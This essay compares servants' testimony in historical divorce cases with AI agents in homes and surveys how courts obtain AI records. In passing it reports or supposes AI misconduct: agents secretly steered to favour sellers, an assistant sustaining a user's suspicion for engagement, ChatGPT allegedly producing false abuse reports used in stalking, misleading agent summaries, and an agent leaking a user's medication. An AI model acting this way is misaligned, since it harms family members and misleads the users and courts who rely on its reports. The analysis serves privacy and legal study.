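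This division between men and women was common but not universal. Several of the Hubbards' servants, both men and women, praised their master's mild temper but admitted he had struck his wife. Susanna Twogood, who had worked there for seven years, took the wife's side and said she had often lent her money for food. Sir George Warren's footman helped carry Lady Warren off while another servant was supposed to be guarding her.

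When a couple separated, the wife might be unable to afford to keep a servant who had sided with her. Beales left the Cremors after three years because the husband abused both her and his wife. She could go home to her father, and Ursula Cremor came there and begged Beales to travel with her to London. Elizabeth Malthus, an apprentice in the Hubbard house, had far less freedom to leave. She complained to her mother that John Hubbard kept trying to force her to sleep with him. To leave, she had to sign away any further legal claim against him, and she lost the money her family had paid for her apprenticeship.

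Dismissal was not always a disaster for servants. Couling notes that seventeenth-century towns were short of them and that city employers often did not ask for references. Elizabeth Grout could leave one house after a fortnight because of how the master treated his wife. But a servant who testified risked her own reputation. Lawyers in the Bound case accused one of the wife's witnesses of having had an illegitimate child and another, the cook-maid, of helping with an affair.

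### Would silence have been kinder, or candour fairer?

Suppose that servants had kept every secret, even in court. Or suppose that they had told everything they knew, to anyone with an interest in it, as soon as they knew it. The cases would have come out differently, but not always in the way that supporters of either rule might expect:

| Case | Complete silence | Complete candour |
|---|---|---|
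| Prescott | The landlady and friends could still have described some attacks, but probably not the last ones | Jane's father might have learned of the beatings years earlier |
| Ashe | The court would have heard less about Sir James's boasts and perhaps nothing of his wife's parting words | Little change, since witnesses had already repeated her most damaging remark |
| Warren | She would still have lost, with less material for satirists | She would probably still have lost, since the judge rejected the evidence he had |
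| Balderston | William might have avoided jail, but the baptisms would still have proved his adultery | Little change |
| Cunliffe | The husband would have lost the nursemaid's crucial evidence | Little change, since she had already told the court what she saw |

Servants' testimony harmed wives who had lovers. Lady Abergavenny was in no danger until servants exposed her, and it is hard to see whom they rescued by doing so, though her husband could argue that he had a right to know whose children would inherit his estate. But servants' silence would also have protected Captain Prescott, and a wife shut in a room with a man like him had far more to lose than a husband with an unfaithful wife.

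Candour would have harmed wives more than husbands while the law punished a wife's adultery so much more heavily, even though it sounds fairer because it would apply to both spouses. It would also have done nothing about servants who lied, as Abbis probably did.

Candid testimony also could not help a wife when the violence it proved fell short of what the law counted as cruelty. In 1753 Francis Holmes came to his wife Sarah's house with two men who offered to hold her down for him. She escaped to a neighbour, who saw Holmes drag her by the hair and sent for a magistrate. The London court granted her a separation, but Sir George Lee, the judge of the Court of Arches, reversed it on appeal and ordered her to live with Holmes. Lee did not doubt that Holmes had attacked her, but he thought that dragging her by the hair once, after they had separated, was not cruel enough. According to Cody,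 lawyers were still citing the decision in 1895.

Completely candid servants would also have told the husband what they knew. Mary Popkin escaped to England while her husband was on a business trip, and a servant who told him everything would have warned him. Beales secretly took food to Ursula Cremor, and other servants smuggled in firewood when her husband refused her a fire. When Prescott found out about the breakfast, he attacked the man carrying it.

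## How far is an AI agent in the home like a servant?

Employers sometimes used furniture in place of servants to avoid being overheard. Thomas Jefferson used dumb-waiters to encourage "a free and unrestricted flow of conversation" among his guests, who could then dine without enslaved people standing in the room. CASTAC's *Dumbwaiters and Smartphones* (2019), an essay on an anthropology blog, points out that "dumb" meant silent, and compares these trays and shelves with Alexa, which talks. Because Alexa also listens, a smart speaker adds the kind of listener that Jefferson used dumb-waiters to keep out of the dining room.

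### Earlier comparisons

A 2006 article compared families living in a smart house with employers of servants in nineteenth-century Britain. It concluded that people did not want household devices to be very human or to have much autonomy. It advised designers to put people firmly in control and to keep devices unseen and unheard as far as possible, much as Patmore advised housemaids. Users of Dots and Muse have since accepted far more autonomy than those families wanted, but their agents do most of their work out of sight, so it is easy to forget the agents are there.

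In *Ask Jeeves*, Krajewski describes servants as people who gathered information, carried messages and sometimes spied. He argues that these jobs passed to telegraph wires and telephone lines in the nineteenth century, and eventually to search engines. His title refers to a search engine whose mascot was a cartoon valet. When that search engine closed in 2026, the online magazine UnHerd (2026) noted that a valet suited today's language models better than early search. A search engine looked things up outside the house, whereas an agent that reads the family's email also has access to their private information.

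In 2017 the law professors Stucke and Ezrachi called assistants such as Siri and Alexa "digital butlers". They warned that a butler could learn how much its user would pay and when the user's willpower was low, and that the company behind it could use this to sell more. A user who distrusted the butler might keep it anyway, because a new one would need training.

*More work for Roomba?* (Coggins, 2022) argues from the history of stoves and washing machines that domestic robots change housework rather than reduce it, since their owners have to learn new skills and take on new duties. Keeping an agent discreet probably brings new duties too. Somebody in the family has to review its permissions and delete its records, just as a mistress had to train a maid.

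A robot can also intrude on privacy without disclosing anything, as Coggins argues in *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots* (2024). Graduate students at MIT who worked late beside Kismet, a robot that imitated facial expressions, put up a curtain because its gaze distracted them. Jefferson had the same trouble with waiters. Even a servant who never repeated a word made people guard their conversation, so a good rule of discretion solves only part of the problem.

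### Presence, access and secrets

In *The DataEconomy@Home*, Ochs describes how medieval households mixed servants and masters, family and strangers, until richer families began to separate them in the early seventeenth century. He thinks smart speakers disturb some people because people now expect a home to be closed to outside listeners. The rules of discretion come from houses where outsiders were often in the room, and they cover what an outsider may repeat. This makes them more useful for a home with an agent than rules made for a family alone. However, diners could see the maid leave after dessert, whereas people can't see when an agent has stopped listening.

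A servant's work determined what she could learn, as permissions do for an agent, but the kinds of information differ. Sarah Nichols carried Mrs Codrington's letters and did not say what was in them. An agent connected to an inbox can read every message, though it may have no information about the state of the bedsheets. Courts once inferred adultery from pillows and locked doors, while an agent's records would more often contain the couple's own words. The old warnings about inference still apply to records such as a hotel booking for two, since the second guest might be a lover or a sister.

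A servant and an AI agent are closely alike in that both must know private things to be useful. Ramonee, the nursemaid in the Cunliffe case, could look after the baby at night only by sleeping in the mother's bedroom, and an AI agent can notice a higher internet bill only by reading the bills. A family cannot keep a useful helper ignorant, so it needs rules about what the helper may pass on. It can still limit what an agent learns by connecting fewer accounts, just as employers used bells and closed doors to limit what servants learned.

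### Motives, conscience and the oath

Lawyers attacked servants' evidence by pointing to wages, bribes, grudges and the need for another job. Servants also had lives outside their employers' homes. Ramonee's home was a house in Patna, apparently a refuge for single women, and Varma concludes that nursemaids like her did not consider themselves part of their master's home. An agent has no other home and no unpaid wages. The judge objected to Lizzie McCabe's testimony on the ground that she wanted to get even with the mistress, but nobody could make that objection to an agent's records. The records may still be biased, but the bias would come from the provider's design or from whoever set the agent up.

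A maid kept quiet at home for fear of a bad reference and testified in court for fear of prison, but neither threat works on an AI agent. If an agent leaks a secret, the law can punish only the provider or a user, and how maids responded to threats is poor evidence of how companies respond to fines. CASTAC suggests that talking appliances may make people more comfortable blaming a machine for what they or its makers have done.

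Moral judgement is harder to compare. In CASTAC's example, a human waiter may feel responsible for a drunken guest and stop serving him, while a dumb-waiter will not. Today's agents fall between the two, since they can weigh reasons and refuse requests. Elizabeth Beales secretly took food to her mistress against her master's wishes, and an agent might well recommend doing the same. But Beales had lived in the house for three years and was risking her job, whereas an agent's judgement comes from training by a company that has never met the family. Her case is evidence that a household sometimes needs someone to disobey its head, but we can learn little from it about whether an agent would disobey at the right moment.

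An oath relies on conscience or fear of a perjury charge, so it would add nothing to an agent's answers. Lawyers could still question an agent, but they would have to separate its stored records from its statements about them, because a summary of a month's messages may leave out the one that matters or include something false. Brougham's way of exposing Majocchi's selective memory would not reveal these errors, because an agent that can search its records could look up where anyone slept equally easily. Comparing the summary with the original messages would be a better test.

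### Ramonee's memory and an agent's log

Ramonee saw two night visits but did not understand what the couple said and fell asleep before Louisa Cunliffe left. Judged only on accuracy, an AI agent listening in the same bungalow would have been a better source. Its log could have included the time of each visit and a translation of the conversation, from which the court might have learned that the two were lovers or that they were discussing Louisa's children.

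The court would also have received far more than it needed. Ramonee could testify only about what she had noticed and still remembered, but a log would cover every night of the visit, along with the quarrels, illnesses and debts of everyone in the ten-room house. A lawyer could search it for a single word, and a clerk could copy it in a moment for people who had never met the family.

Servants also left, and could then be hard to find. When the Calcutta court's messenger went looking for Ramonee in 1823, she had been gone for about three years. Varma notes that we know about her home in Patna only because the court could not find her at once. An agent's records, by contrast, stay where the provider keeps them until somebody deletes them.

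This difference weakens the historical case for compelled disclosure more than any other. English courts had great power over witnesses, but witnesses forgot things, misunderstood them, moved away and died, which limited how much a court could learn about a family. The same power over a searchable log would expose much more, so the precedent of housemaids' testimony can't justify it by itself. Families and courts would need deliberate limits to replace forgetting, such as Caesar Hawkins's habit of destroying old notes and Augustus Hervey's offer to strike out needless indecent evidence.

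A long log can also look more complete than it is, because someone who wants to hide an affair from an agent can use a second phone that the agent doesn't monitor.

### Who employs the agent?

Servants often had to choose between husband and wife, but they seldom reported to a company outside the house. In *Alexa, Tell Me about Your Mother*, Lingel and Crawford (2020) trace the secretary from a lockable writing desk to an office worker and then to an AI assistant. The word "secretary" first meant a person entrusted with secrets. They write that the AI version has "two masters", the user and the technology company. In 2019, leaks and investigations revealed that Amazon, Apple and Google were keeping recordings of people talking to their assistants and asking contractors to listen, without telling the users. Apple and Google stopped after a public outcry.

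Stucke and Ezrachi doubted that the user was the butler's real master, because the user did not pay its wages. Subscribers do pay for Dots, which weakens this argument, but a fee does not remove a provider's other interests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent that a platform has secretly instructed to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, would treat this as disloyal. But *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that conversational agents currently owe their users no fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in another person's interest. Such a duty would at least require an agent to disclose a conflict of interest.

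The provider's conflict of interest could extend well beyond shopping if the user's marriage is failing. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that an assistant optimised to keep people engaged may confirm a judgement it should question. A husband who suspects his wife might ask his agent about her every night, and a provider that profited from his attention would gain if the agent sustained his suspicion.

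The nearest historical parallel is the Brown household in Jersey City. Judge Vredenburgh distrusted four new servants there, partly because he thought the husband or his detective had placed them in the house. By the same reasoning, a family should know whose instructions an agent follows before relying on its reports.

Even an agent with no hidden instructions has to know whom it represents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) observes that most research assumes one user with one goal, although agents increasingly deal with other people on that user's behalf. These people may flatter the agent, pressure it or invent an emergency to get information. The paper says the agent must stay loyal to the person it represents. That rule is clear enough when the other party is a phone company, but much less clear when it is the user's wife, whose own appointments and illnesses are in the agent's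 memory.

A provider can also protect a family better than a servant could, because a housemaid could not afford lawyers to fight a subpoena. When police in Bentonville, Arkansas, obtained a warrant for recordings from a murder suspect's Amazon Echo, Amazon asked the court to quash it unless the police met a higher standard. According to Stucke and Ezrachi, the company handed over the data only after the defendant consented.

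### One rule for millions of homes

Haywood could tell maids to keep quiet, but each maid decided for herself. Jane Harrison stepped in to protect her mistress, while Martha Cooper was too frightened to do so. A provider, by contrast, can give every copy of its agent the same rule overnight. Siri had 41.4 million monthly users in the United States in 2017, according to Lingel and Crawford. If an agent served ten million homes and revealed a secret to the wrong spouse in one of every ten thousand, it would harm a thousand families.

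A uniform rule is also easier to evade. John Cremor reportedly learned from a lawsuit not to hit his wife in public. If all agents of the same make ignored threats below a certain volume, violent husbands could learn the limit from one another. But a provider can correct a bad rule everywhere at once. It can also publish the rule for outsiders to criticise, which was not possible when each footman followed his own conscience.

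*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines the worry about using a single algorithm for all decisions of one kind. It gives reasons to doubt that this makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere, and it finds that arguments about people's agency count both for and against a single algorithm. It also finds that using a variety of algorithms is better on informational grounds, provided that the single algorithm is no better than each of the alternatives. A provider that wants one rule of discretion for every home should therefore have good evidence that its rule is better than the others.

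The servants' court cases can show how a rule goes wrong, but not which rule does the least harm on average, because no court ever compared large numbers of households under Haywood's rule with large numbers under a looser one.

### Are divorce cases a fair sample?

Divorce records come from marriages that failed, and often from couples with money for lawyers. Servants who kept their employers' secrets left no depositions. Varma adds that servants in the Indian trials testified to prove the wife's guilt, not to describe the home. Treating these records as typical would therefore overestimate how often servants talked and how often wives were unfaithful.

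Failed marriages are the right sample for some questions, though. Spouses and courts will want an agent's records mostly when a marriage is breaking down, so it helps to know what happened to servants then. Witnesses also described ordinary life in passing, as Ramonee did when she explained who slept in which room. Aston (2022) argues that the Divorce Court's petition files contain rich detail about witnesses and children as well as spouses, and could teach historians much about class and gender. These files can widen the sample, but every couple in them went to court, so we depend more on the manuals for contented households.

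### Should anyone copy the masters' rules?

Employers shaped the rules of discretion largely for their own benefit, so it is fair to ask why a modern household should adopt any of them. In a chapter, Coggins and Steffen Steinert warn that robots built to follow existing norms can reproduce bias, outdated customs, and hardships that many people already face.

Some reasons for discretion do not depend on rank. Haywood's warning that outsiders can combine harmless details applies to any family. A rule that was unfair to a tired girl of sixteen may do no wrong to software, but it can still be unfair to someone else in the house. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) studies domestic workers in the UK who work around their employers' AI devices. It identifies threats including AI analysis of what the devices collect and data that links one household to another. It also finds that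 employment agencies help set how much surveillance is considered normal. Data that followed a nanny to her next job could work like a character (an employer's reference) that she never got to read.

If an agent told its owner everything and outsiders nothing, the nanny or a frightened wife could end up in the weak position servants once held. A reasonable test for an old rule is whether the person with the least power in the home would have good reason to accept it. Haywood's advice about trifles passes this test, but Roberts's advice to bear an unjust master with patience fails it.

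### A diary, a recorder or a witness?

The comparison with servants may also encourage too much trust. Lingel and Crawford argue that people trust AI secretaries because they trusted human ones, or at least the cultural idea of them. It might be safer to think of an agent as a diary or a recording device:

| | Diary | Recorder | Live-in servant | Embedded AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds | What the owner wrote | Every sound or image in range | What she noticed, understood and remembered | Whatever its permissions cover, and its own inferences |
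| Can it tell someone on its own initiative? | No | No | Yes | Yes, if its design allows |
| What a court should check | Who wrote it, and why | Gaps and tampering | Honesty, motive and opportunity to see | Gaps, tampering, design and the accuracy of summaries |

No single comparison fits everything an agent does. Suppose a wife dictates a private note about leaving her husband, and a smart speaker records their argument the same evening. The next day he asks the agent where she is, and it answers that she is seeing a solicitor. Only the answer resembles a maid talking, because the agent selected a fact and gave it to someone. The history of servants is most useful for judging answers like this one, and summaries in which an agent interprets what it has stored. The note is much like a diary entry, so the treatment of private papers is a better guide to it, as the treatment of tapes is for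 the recording.

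## Can a court obtain what an AI agent knows about a family?

In an American divorce, a court can usually obtain an agent's records by ordering the spouse who has the account to hand them over. The other spouse will find it much harder to get them from the provider, because a 1986 federal law probably forbids the provider to release them. Police who suspect a crime can go to the provider with a warrant. Most of the rulings so far are about chatbots, so applying them to an agent that also reads the family's email takes some guesswork.

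### Ordering a spouse to produce the records

Before a civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. It covers anything in a party's "possession, custody, or control", including files on another company's servers. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal court ruled that Detroit controlled text messages held by its pager company, because the city could ask for them, and ordered the city to authorise their release. A Kansas court later made a litigant consent to the release of his emails. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and concludes that anyone who can log in and download a chat history controls it. Under that reasoning, a subscriber to Dots or Muse would struggle to deny controlling their chat history.

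The demand has to be relevant and proportionate to what is at stake. A judge who is unsure can read the records privately first. Judge Grant Dorfman did this in Texas before ruling on 3 June 2026 that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations could qualify for protection, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). In a divorce, the judge could also use that reading to remove scandalous material the case does not need, as Augustus Hervey proposed in 1768.

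People outside the lawsuit have less protection. If a nanny texted her employer about her own pregnancy, the message may be in the agent's memory, and the employer can generally produce it without asking her.

### Heppner, Warner and Assini

Litigants have tried to keep their conversations with AI out of evidence by invoking attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

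Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, tried both. After he learned he was the target of a criminal investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, and he typed in things his lawyers had told him. FBI agents searched his home when they arrested him in November 2025 and took about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers admitted they had not asked him to use Claude.

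Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected Heppner's conversations with Claude. The privilege did not apply, in part because Claude is not a lawyer. Heppner also could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on his conversations and disclose them to others, including regulators. Nor had he sought legal advice in the sense the privilege requires, since Claude disclaims giving any. The work-product doctrine did not apply because, in Rakoff's view, it exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had acted on his own. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, which could then have counted as their assistant. Massachusetts judges had made the same allowance for lawyers' clerks and interpreters in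 1851.

On 10 February 2026, the same day Rakoff first announced his ruling, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Sohyon Warner was suing a company, Gilbarco, without a lawyer, and Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) refused the demand because it was late and the material was barely relevant, if at all. He added that the federal rule on work product protects what a party prepares as well as what a lawyer prepares. Warner would have lost this protection only by disclosing the material to her opponent, or in a way likely to get it into her opponent's hands. Using ChatGPT did neither, he wrote, since AI programs are "tools, not persons".

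Patti's order also made Warner sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor, though she could withhold her notes on the lawsuit. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a case, regardless of how intimate it is.

In the New York case, a business dispute, the plaintiffs were suing John Recchio, the former president of a lending company, who represented himself. They subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and replies he had used to write court papers, and for any that mentioned the plaintiffs, the company or the case. Fischer (2026) quashed the subpoena on 4 June in *Assini v. Hayward*. She followed a Colorado ruling from March, *Morgan v. V2X*, which held that people who use AI to prepare their own cases can reasonably expect some privacy even though they know a company stores what they type. The plaintiffs said they would appeal (The Law Reporters, *Judge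 Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, 2026).

These rulings conflict less than they appear to. Heppner faced criminal charges and had lawyers, while Warner and Recchio were in civil suits and had no lawyers. A divorcing wife who has a lawyer but asks an AI for advice falls between these cases, and a court could rule either way.

The disagreement makes no difference to most of what a household agent stores, because all three rulings were about material that someone wrote for a legal case. A calendar, a hotel receipt or a recording of an argument made before anyone had spoken to a lawyer is not work product under any of them. A special privilege would also be hard to justify under Wigmore's conditions. Rakoff thought that every recognised privilege needs "a trusting human relationship", which an AI cannot offer. A court could therefore obtain the agent's ordinary records about as easily as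 it could once obtain what a chambermaid knew.

### Sending a subpoena to the provider

A suspicious husband may prefer to ask the provider, in case his wife leaves something out. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 probably stops him. Companies that transmit, store or process electronic communications for the public may not knowingly disclose the contents of a user's communications unless an exception applies. The Act has exceptions for law enforcement and for the user's consent, but none for civil subpoenas. For that reason, a federal court in California protected private messages on Facebook and MySpace in *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010).

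The Act seems to protect both a user's prompts and an AI's replies, although it was written with messages between people in mind. Pfefferkorn (2026) reaches this conclusion in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*. She notes that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than twenty years, even though there is only a computer at the other end. Courts have also counted words typed into a search engine as contents. But Colorado Lawyer noted in mid-2026 that no reported decision had squarely settled whether the Act covers conversations with AI. Fischer did not settle it either, because she quashed the subpoena to OpenAI without mentioning the Act.

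Even if the Act applies, it protects contents much more strongly than facts about the account. A provider may be able to tell a husband when his wife opened her account, but not what she said to the agent.

A California decision could open a much larger gap. Adrian Pina, charged with murdering his brother, sought material from the social media companies Meta and Snap. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal ruled that the Act did not restrict the companies, because they access and use their customers' information for their own business. The digital rights group EFF has urged the state's Supreme Court to overrule the decision. If the Court of Appeal's reasoning stands, an AI provider that trains on its users' conversations will have trouble claiming the Act's protection. A provider that cannot read those conversations, as Meta promises for a later version of Muse, would have a stronger claim.

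California's view matters beyond the state. In its rules for civil requests, OpenAI (2026) accepts American subpoenas only if they come from certain California courts or a California court has approved them. A wife in Ohio who wants her husband's records from OpenAI therefore has to go through a California court. OpenAI may object if she has not first exhausted her attempts to get the records from her husband. It says it will notify the user before disclosing anything, where it legally can, but this notice goes to the account holder and does not help a relative or nanny whose messages are in the same records.

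A provider is less able to refuse a demand for records when it is itself being sued. In a copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs. The law firm Jones Walker explains that Judge Stein gave users' privacy less weight because they had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, unlike people whose phones are tapped. Courts in these cases also expect safeguards such as removing names.

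In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked and to give her lawyers copies of his chats within four days. This was an emergency order in a suit against OpenAI. A spouse in an ordinary divorce, where the provider is not a party, could not obtain chats this way.

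### Outside the United States

OpenAI's users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area, which includes the European Union, deal with its Irish company. A spouse in Lyon who wants records from the provider has to serve the papers in Dublin under Irish law and the rules on cross-border service. This is slow and expensive, so the order to the other spouse will probably matter even more in Europe.

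English family courts expect divorcing couples to disclose their finances fully without being asked. They can also order someone outside the case to produce documents when this is necessary to decide it fairly. But a spouse may not take the other's papers. In *Imerman v Tchenguiz* (2010), the wife's brother had copied many of her husband's files from a server in an office the two men shared. The Court of Appeal ruled that the files were confidential, even from a wife, and had to go back to the husband's lawyers, who would disclose whatever the law required. By the same reasoning, a husband should not search his wife's agent without her permission. In the United States, getting into her account this way could break the Stored Communications Act, which punishes unauthorised access as well as restricting what providers may disclose.

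### Police with a warrant

Criminal investigators can obtain conversations from the provider much more easily. Pfefferkorn reports that OpenAI's policy is to release the contents of conversations only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders. The FBI has already used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Governments still make few requests for the contents of AI conversations. According to OpenAI, it received 75 in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 of these cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so police are very unlikely to ask for any particular family's records. Anthropic tells users when a government asks for their data unless it believes the law forbids telling them or there is an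 emergency.

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court strengthened the argument for requiring a warrant. Police investigating a robbery had obtained Google's location records for every phone near a credit union, and one of them led to Okello Chatrie. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires a warrant. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) points out that the majority compared the records to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which users reasonably regard as their own even on Google's servers. An agent's memory consists largely of such things. But the ruling covers only location data, and the Court left a lower court to decide whether the police's warrant was valid.

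*Chatrie* fits poorly with Rakoff's view that Heppner gave up his confidentiality by accepting a privacy policy. The legal tests differ, since *Chatrie* concerns police searches and Rakoff was addressing attorney-client privilege. But if people reasonably regard a calendar on Google's servers as their own, it seems harsh to treat a private note to Claude like something they told a stranger.

Users' data may get less protection with agents than with chatbots. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports a panel's warning that users who rely on layers of agents and plug-ins might find it harder to claim an expectation of privacy, because so many companies can see the data. A dot connected to a dozen apps is this kind of system.

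Providers sometimes contest a warrant for recordings, as Amazon did in the Arkansas Echo case until the suspect consented to their release. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge in 2017, so no jury evaluated the recordings. Police can also bypass the provider by obtaining conversations from the user's home. They got Heppner's that way, so the provider's policy on warrants did not protect him.

### What deleting records can cost

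The surgeon Caesar Hawkins was free to destroy old notes when no lawsuit was expected. Under American law, a person has to keep relevant evidence once she reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files for divorce. At that point, Colorado Lawyer advises lawyers to tell clients to export and keep their prompts, the AI's replies and their account settings.

Under the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve evidence and it cannot be recovered, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can presume that it would have hurt that party's case, or even decide the case against them. Most divorces are in state courts, whose rules vary, but a judge deciding custody without a jury is free to draw harsh conclusions about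 a parent who wiped an account the week after moving out.

Agents make it easy to destroy evidence without realizing it. The agent Muse will forget a fact on request, so a husband who, during a separation, tells it to forget a weekend in Brighton may have destroyed evidence. An agent that prunes its memory automatically could do the same, so someone has to turn that feature off.

Deleting a conversation may not remove the provider's copy either. In May 2025, a court in the copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. As a result, OpenAI kept the deleted conversations of millions of people with no connection to the lawsuit. The company objected that this violated its users' trust, but the order remained in effect until that autumn.

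The duty to preserve evidence is hardest on someone in danger. Dentons' *What Happens When You Ask AI About Your Divorce?* gives the hypothetical example of Maria, who uses an AI to plan her escape from an abusive husband. If he can get into her devices, she has good reason to erase the plan. Her safest course is probably to give her lawyer a complete copy before she deletes anything.

### What is known from actual divorces

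The cases involving Heppner, Warner and Assini were not divorces, and most of what lawyers have published about AI records in divorce is prediction. Maria is one of four invented clients in the Dentons article. Another, Sarah, tells a chatbot what her lawyer said about an old allegation and asks how to argue the point. Dentons expects that her husband could obtain the conversation. This follows from *Heppner*, but Dentons does not discuss the civil rulings that went the other way. Ward and Smith's *Your Divorce Attorney Wants You to Stop Using ChatGPT* bases a similar warning on *Heppner*. Lawyers have good reason to be cautious, since they lose nothing by telling a client to stay off ChatGPT.

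In at least one report from practice, *AI chat history*, William London (2026) wrote in September that his California firm had seen "an influx of cases" in which AI played some role. Those cases could include one where a husband used ChatGPT to translate a document, so the report is not evidence that judges are ordering spouses to hand over their logs. But spouses already fight over each other's texts and emails, and a family court has little reason to treat an agent's copy of the same message differently.

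### Can a court rely on the log?

An agent's records include several kinds of evidence, which can be wrong in different ways. A stored email is as reliable as any other email. A transcript of speech is less reliable. If a father says "I can't pick up Leo" and the system records "I can pick up Leo," his warning becomes a broken promise. The system may also confuse his voice with that of a teenage son who sounds like him, or an actor on television. If the provider kept the audio, a judge can listen to it, but otherwise there may be nothing to check the transcript against.

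Summaries carry the greatest risk because the agent decides what matters and how to connect it. If a wife said she would think about sharing custody, her husband's agent might record that she agreed. The woman suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT wrote false clinical reports describing her as abusive and dangerous, and that her ex-boyfriend sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. Nobody has proved this in court, but such a report could mislead a custody evaluator who did not know where it came from.

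Missing context is harder to detect, because every entry in the log may be accurate. If an agent records a couple's quarrels in the kitchen but not their apologies in the car, its log will make the marriage look much angrier than it was.

A lawyer could cross-examine a maid whose testimony in Parliament or a criminal conversation suit looked doubtful, but nobody can usefully cross-examine an AI agent. The spouse who typed or spoke the words can answer for them, and American courts usually let one side use the other's own statements. An employee of the provider can explain how the company stores its logs, but not what happened in the home. An expert can testify about how often the system mishears people. But no witness can answer for the agent's own conclusions. American courts have generally held that purely automatic output is not hearsay because no person made the statement, so the rule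 that normally keeps out statements by absent witnesses does not apply. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft rule that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert testimony when no expert presents it.

One could ask the agent to explain itself. Prosecutors in *Heppner* did something like this when they asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and Rakoff quoted its answer that it was not a lawyer. The answer was probably typical, but Claude gave it to the government, in a different conversation, after it had written Heppner several reports on his defence. A witness who told the defendant one thing and the prosecutor another would have been questioned closely about the difference. A court that receives an agent's summary should insist on the originals, as with the letters in Queen Caroline's case.

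### One custody dispute by all three routes

Suppose Nora and Daniel, who live in Colorado, are fighting over custody of their six-year-old son, Leo. Daniel says Nora was drunk when she drove Leo home from a party on 6 March. Nora's agent reads her email and receipts. On 7 March she wrote to her sister that she should never have driven home. In its summary of the week, the agent wrote that she drove Leo home after drinking. In April, after Daniel filed for custody, Nora had the agent write an account of the evening to show her lawyer, who had not asked for one.

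| Record | From Nora, through discovery | From the provider, by civil subpoena | From the provider, by warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to her sister | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| The agent's summary | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Account for her lawyer | Uncertain, as *Heppner* and *Warner* point in different directions | Probably not, and Nora could also object as Recchio did | Probably, though she could ask a judge to keep it out of evidence |
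| Date she opened the account | Yes, if it matters | Possibly | Yes |

Daniel should start by requesting the records from Nora. His lawyer asks for everything the agent holds about 6 March, and the judge will probably allow it, because a parent's drunk driving bears directly on a child's safety. Nora could much more easily resist a demand for two years of her conversations. If she deletes the email after receiving the request, she may end up worse off than if she had handed it over, particularly since her sister has a copy.

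If Daniel doesn't trust Nora to produce everything, he can try the provider. If the provider is OpenAI, he needs a subpoena that a California court has approved, and OpenAI will probably notify Nora, tell him to exhaust his options for getting the records from her first, and cite the Stored Communications Act. A better plan is to ask the Colorado judge to order Nora to consent to the release, as the Kansas court did with the emails.

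Daniel cannot get a warrant himself. He can report Nora to the police, who may not think a drive several weeks ago is worth investigating. If they obtain her records, the records go to the prosecutor, and Daniel may learn what is in them only if the case reaches open court.

Suppose now that Nora had come to the party straight from a night shift and drunk nothing. She emailed her sister that she should not have driven, because she had nearly fallen asleep at the wheel. The agent combined this email with a receipt for two bottles of wine, which were a present for the hosts, and wrote that she had been drinking. Its summary is false, although the email and the receipt are both genuine. The email may still hurt her, since falling asleep at the wheel is also dangerous. But to find out whether she had been drinking, the judge would do better to hear from Nora and the other guests than to rely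 on the summary.

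## How well do AI agents keep family matters private when no court is involved?

Current AI models seldom state a user's secret outright in an ordinary message when instructed to be careful. But they often include details that let the recipient guess it, and they leak much more when a task calls for a full account or when several people share an AI's memory. Most of the evidence comes from tests with invented users and simulated recipients, so the numbers are better for comparing models than for predicting what will happen in a real family.

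### From a midnight question to a mother-in-law

Suppose Priya asks her agent about the side effects of an antidepressant she has just started. Weeks later, she asks it to write to her mother-in-law, Anita, about a weekend visit. The agent's message suggests a late breakfast on Sunday and explains that Priya's new medication makes her drowsy in the mornings. Anita has not asked about Priya's health, and nobody has tampered with the agent.

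The disclosure began when the agent saved the fact. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96 per cent of the entries without being asked. About a third of the users had health information in memory. Priya may therefore not know that the note about her medication exists.

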